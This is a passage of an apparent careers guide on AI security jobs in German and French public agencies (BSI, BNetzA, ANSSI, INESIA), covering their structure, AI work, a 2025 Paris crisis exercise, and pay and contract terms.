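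The institute would therefore need an exemption from the Besserstellungsverbot as well as a new legal form. Pralle and colleagues suggest following SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, which is a limited company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government. A 2023 law allows SPRIND to decide for itself to pay more where there are compelling reasons. SPRIND can also carry 30% of its annual federal funding into later years, which would help an institute whose research priorities may change within weeks. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, also calls for a legal exemption.

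A GmbH would not by itself make the institute independent, because the government, as sole owner, could appoint the company's director and issue instructions. An exemption would also need funding. Proposals in Germany range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, about as much as the British institute receives, but the government has not committed to any of them. Until parliament passes a law granting the exemption, applicants should expect ordinary federal pay.

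### Is the BSI the main state route?

For AI security, it probably is. The BSI did most of the German government's work in this field before 2026, has two units devoted to AI and supplies half of the new institute's core. It also hires regularly and on permanent contracts, while it is not yet clear whether the institute will hire anyone directly.

The case is much weaker for AI safety, which in the institute is the BNetzA's responsibility. Someone who wants to study whether a model might escape human control would have reason to look at the BNetzA first, but its other AI work mostly involves applying the AI Act. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) describes an advice service for companies and a "regulatory sandbox", where smaller firms can develop and test AI systems under official guidance. This is useful work for lawyers and engineers interested in regulation, but it offers little practice in testing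 the most advanced models. Neither agency has a long record in that kind of safety research.

The BSI's place in the institute may not last either. Bitkom wants the Digital Ministry to take the lead and the institute to avoid duplicating the work of the BSI and the BNetzA. *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the parliamentary lobby register by Kira, a German centre for AI risks, calls for an independent scientific institute that is not a regulator. The main argument for separation is that AI companies need to be able to trust the institute. A company might show it an unreleased model, and the BNetzA might then use what it learned to ask the European Commission to take action against the company. The same concern applies to the BSI because it has its own enforcement powers in information security.

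Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should perhaps share only general findings with the two agencies and keep confidential information about particular developers to itself. This would make companies more willing to cooperate, but the BSI's specialists would not see some of the most interesting results. A person who joins the BSI now will gain relevant experience and a security clearance, but may have to apply for a job at the institute like anyone else if it later becomes a separate company.

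## France: AI work and jobs at ANSSI

INESIA, France's national AI institute, opened 19 months before AISI Deutschland, but it relies on its members' staff. Of those members, ANSSI is the obvious one to apply to for AI security work with the French state.

### How ANSSI is organised

ANSSI had 658 employees in 2025, well under half as many as the BSI. Their average age was 38. Contract staff made up 87% of the workforce, civil servants 10% and military personnel 3%. This helps outside specialists, because contract staff do not have to pass the competitive examinations through which France recruits most of its civil servants.

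The agency has two sites in Paris, at the Hôtel des Invalides and the Tour Mercure. It also has offices at the Campus Cyber in La Défense, the business district west of the city, and at ArteFact in Rennes, Brittany.

ANSSI divides its work among four sub-directorates. Expertise develops good practice and helps improve the security products and services on the market. Operations defends important systems and runs CERT-FR. Strategy works on French, European and international policy. Resources handles money, staff, buildings and legal advice. A separate unit, the Controls and Supervision mission, checks compliance with certain European and French rules.

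### Where the AI work is done

ANSSI has worked on AI since 2017. At first it mainly researched detection, which means finding traces of an attack in large amounts of data. In 2022 it widened its work to the security of AI systems and to other uses of AI in defence. It divides the field into the same three strands as the BSI but gives priority to protecting AI systems.

The research on detection continues in a laboratory for data exploration and detection. In 2025 its staff studied graph foundation models, which are AI models trained to analyse networks of connected things, such as the computers in a company. If a computer in the accounts department suddenly contacts dozens of servers it has never used, such a model might flag this as a possible intrusion, even in a company whose data it was not trained on. ANSSI also sees possible uses in threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their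 methods.

Three other laboratories specialise in cryptography, hardware and software architecture, and wireless technology. Much of their work doesn't involve AI. In 2025, for example, they compared ways of encrypting data on Android phones. But ANSSI also began preparing that year to involve its laboratories more widely in AI security, and it has since published an opinion on recent AI advances in mathematics and their consequences for cryptography.

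Certification is a more immediate task. In 2025 ANSSI worked with French and foreign partners on methods for evaluating AI systems. A certificate is only useful if competent testers would reach the same verdict on the same product, which is harder with a language model because it may resist an attack in one wording and fail against it in another. According to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026), ANSSI faced heavy demand to assess systems that contain AI and invited bids in August for a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations. The agency evidently does not consider its method settled, so specialists who join now may be able to influence it.

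ANSSI's staff also help other parts of the government use AI safely. They supported the introduction of Albert, a generative AI tool developed by DINUM, the state's digital directorate. In June 2025 ANSSI and three partners, including the data protection authority CNIL, started PANAME, a project to build an open-source library for privacy audits of AI models. Such an audit might test whether someone can recover personal data from a trained model. The partners planned to release the library in 2026.

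ANSSI has work for policy specialists on the EU AI Act. In September 2025 the French government decided to leave market surveillance to the authorities already responsible for each sector, coordinated by the directorates for enterprise (DGE) and for competition and consumer protection (DGCCRF). ANSSI will advise these authorities on the cybersecurity of AI systems, a supporting role much like the BSI's in Germany. ANSSI also follows the European standards for high-risk systems and held an expert workshop on AI with the BSI in 2025.

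### The crisis exercise at the Paris summit

On 11 February 2025, during the Paris AI summit, ANSSI ran a crisis exercise at the Campus Cyber because it believed that AI specialists and cybersecurity specialists were not cooperating enough. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) describes the exercise in detail. More than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, as did about 70 companies, from start-ups to the largest technology firms.

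The organisers divided the participants among crisis rooms so that each room had a mix of skills. Two facilitators led each room, one a specialist in crisis management and the other in AI security. They revealed the scenario gradually and asked the group questions, such as how it would find out which data the AI system could access, or how it would trace an attack that had already happened.

In the first part of the scenario, opportunistic attackers exploited a critical flaw in an open-source model designed for office work, and data leaked through a company's AI assistant. In the second, a hostile state poisoned an airport's video surveillance data, compromising a critical control system that relied on AI.

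Much of what the participants recommended would apply to any computer system, such as dividing networks into separate zones and auditing suppliers. Other recommendations dealt with problems particular to AI:

- Retraining a damaged model is expensive, so an organisation may need to switch to another model for a time or adjust only some of the model's parameters.
- Critical processes need a manual procedure that staff can follow when the AI system is out of action.
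- Public warnings about vulnerabilities should make sense to data scientists, who often run the affected systems but may not be used to reading security bulletins.
- Operators should keep a record of a model's written reasoning so that investigators can look for the origin of abnormal behaviour.

The last of these helps only as far as the model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The list summarises the discussions and does not bind the participants or the organisers.

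A day later, ANSSI published its own conclusions from the summit in *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). It considered conventional attacks, such as taking over an administrator's account, the most credible threat to AI systems. It also described a case of poisoned video surveillance much like the one at the airport, and repeated the warning in the Paris risk analysis about the effort involved. The second part of the exercise therefore rehearsed a scenario that ANSSI thought fairly unlikely in the near future.

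The scenario was still worth rehearsing because, as ANSSI pointed out, the root cause of an AI system's error is unusually hard to identify. After a suspected attack, security staff may not be able to tell quickly whether the system can be trusted, and the organisation may have to work without it for a long time. At the airport, people might have to go back to watching the screens for weeks.

### What Vincent Strubel thinks of AI

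After the summit, ANSSI's director general, Strubel, called for AI and cybersecurity experts to work together on a realistic assessment of risks and opportunities, far from the "marchands de peur" (merchants of fear) and the "marchands de rêve" (merchants of dreams). In his foreword to the agency's 2025 report, he wrote that technological upheavals require ANSSI to rethink its methods, and he named the growing number of vulnerabilities among the risks to consider.

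The agency made a similar argument at a hearing on digital sovereignty before the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. It said the fundamental challenge was basic, long-standing vulnerabilities that are present everywhere. A growing number of attacks was exposing them, and it expected AI to speed up attackers and others alike. If so, AI makes old weaknesses more urgent, and a security engineer who can find and fix them remains as valuable as someone who understands how models work. The argument is plausible for attacks on ordinary networks. It applies less to an AI agent that causes damage without any attacker, a problem closer to INESIA's subject.

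### INESIA

INESIA's four members are ANSSI; Inria, the national research institute for digital science; LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital regulation. The institute officially opened on 31 January 2025, shortly before the summit (LNE, 2025). The SGDSN, which includes ANSSI, steers it with the DGE, the enterprise directorate.

INESIA's members bring different skills. LNE has specialised in measuring AI performance for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. PEReN advises on performance and robustness under the AI Act. ANSSI would naturally contribute its knowledge of how attackers work and how to test a system's defences, although following INESIA's development is only one of seven priorities in its AI work.

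INESIA's researchers and engineers come from these four bodies, and it does not appear to employ scientists of its own. A candidate would therefore apply to one of the four and should ask at the interview how much of the job involves INESIA, because someone hired by ANSSI might spend very little time on INESIA's work.

According to ANSSI, the institute's programme has three strands: support for AI regulation, systemic risks, and the performance and reliability of AI systems. Its scientific task is to identify, measure and counter the risks that AI models may pose to the nation's fundamental interests. This remit is broader than ANSSI's usual work. The systemic risks strand is probably the closest to the British institute's research on dangerous capabilities and loss of control. France takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes through INESIA.

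The institute published its first work on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after it opened, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). Boursorama presents this as part of France's attempt to gain influence in AI security, though the country is far behind the United States and China in building models. The publication came four weeks after the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), which stressed shared responsibility for making advanced AI safe, secure and useful.

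Researchers may find more opportunities at Inria. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reports that Inria started a €13.5 million programme in September 2026 to evaluate the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. The funding is part of France 2030, a national investment plan. The programme belongs to Inria rather than INESIA, but its subject overlaps heavily with INESIA's.

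### Contracts, pay and clearance

Most people who join ANSSI sign a public-law contract. Under general French civil service rules, a fixed-term contract lasts at most three years. The employer can renew it up to a total of six years, after which any further contract must be permanent. A state employer can also offer a permanent contract from the start. Applicants may want to ask which type ANSSI is offering, since the BSI advertises many comparable posts as permanent.

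French contract staff have no common pay table like the German TVöD. The employer sets the salary based on the post's duties and the candidate's qualifications and experience. This leaves more room to negotiate than a fixed grade does, but candidates may not learn what a job pays until late in the process, so it is sensible to ask for a salary range before the interview.

State employees in France can usually work from home up to three days a week if their duties permit, but work on classified material can't be done from home. Because ANSSI handles such material, candidates should expect a security clearance procedure that may take several months. People without French nationality should ask whether a post is open to them before they apply.

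The Ministry of the Armed Forces has its own AI security jobs, for example at its AI agency, AMIAD. They are easy to mistake for ANSSI jobs because AMIAD contributed to the same Paris risk analysis, but they serve the armed forces and require a separate application.

### Students and doctoral researchers

ANSSI takes interns and apprentices, whom it does not count among its 658 employees. It has also supervised several doctoral theses on cybersecurity and AI. A thesis is probably the most direct way into ANSSI's laboratories for someone interested in research, but the student also has to enrol at a university and find an academic supervisor.

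Students choosing a degree can look for SecNumedu, ANSSI's label for higher-education courses in cybersecurity, which 26 courses held in 2025. The label does not indicate whether a course teaches machine learning, so students may have to learn that elsewhere. ANSSI also runs a competition, the France Cybersecurity Challenge, which lasted ten days in April 2025. A good result would give applicants with little work experience concrete evidence of their skills.

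### Money for new posts

France's national cybersecurity strategy for 2026 to 2030, published in January 2026, calls for training more specialists. This suggests that employers, including ANSSI, have difficulty finding enough of them.

The budget is growing too, though it is hard to tell how many jobs will result. Senators Cadic and Vallet examined the 2026 budget bill in *Un budget 2026 en hausse face aux cyberattaques et menaces hybrides*. The bill raised spending on the coordination of security and defence by 6%, from €406 million to €431 million. That sum covers much more than ANSSI, whose own 2025 budget was €44.2 million excluding salaries. Of this, €16.3 million came from a government amendment in September 2025 to help carry out the new strategy. The amendment funded projects and equipment, but not additional staff.
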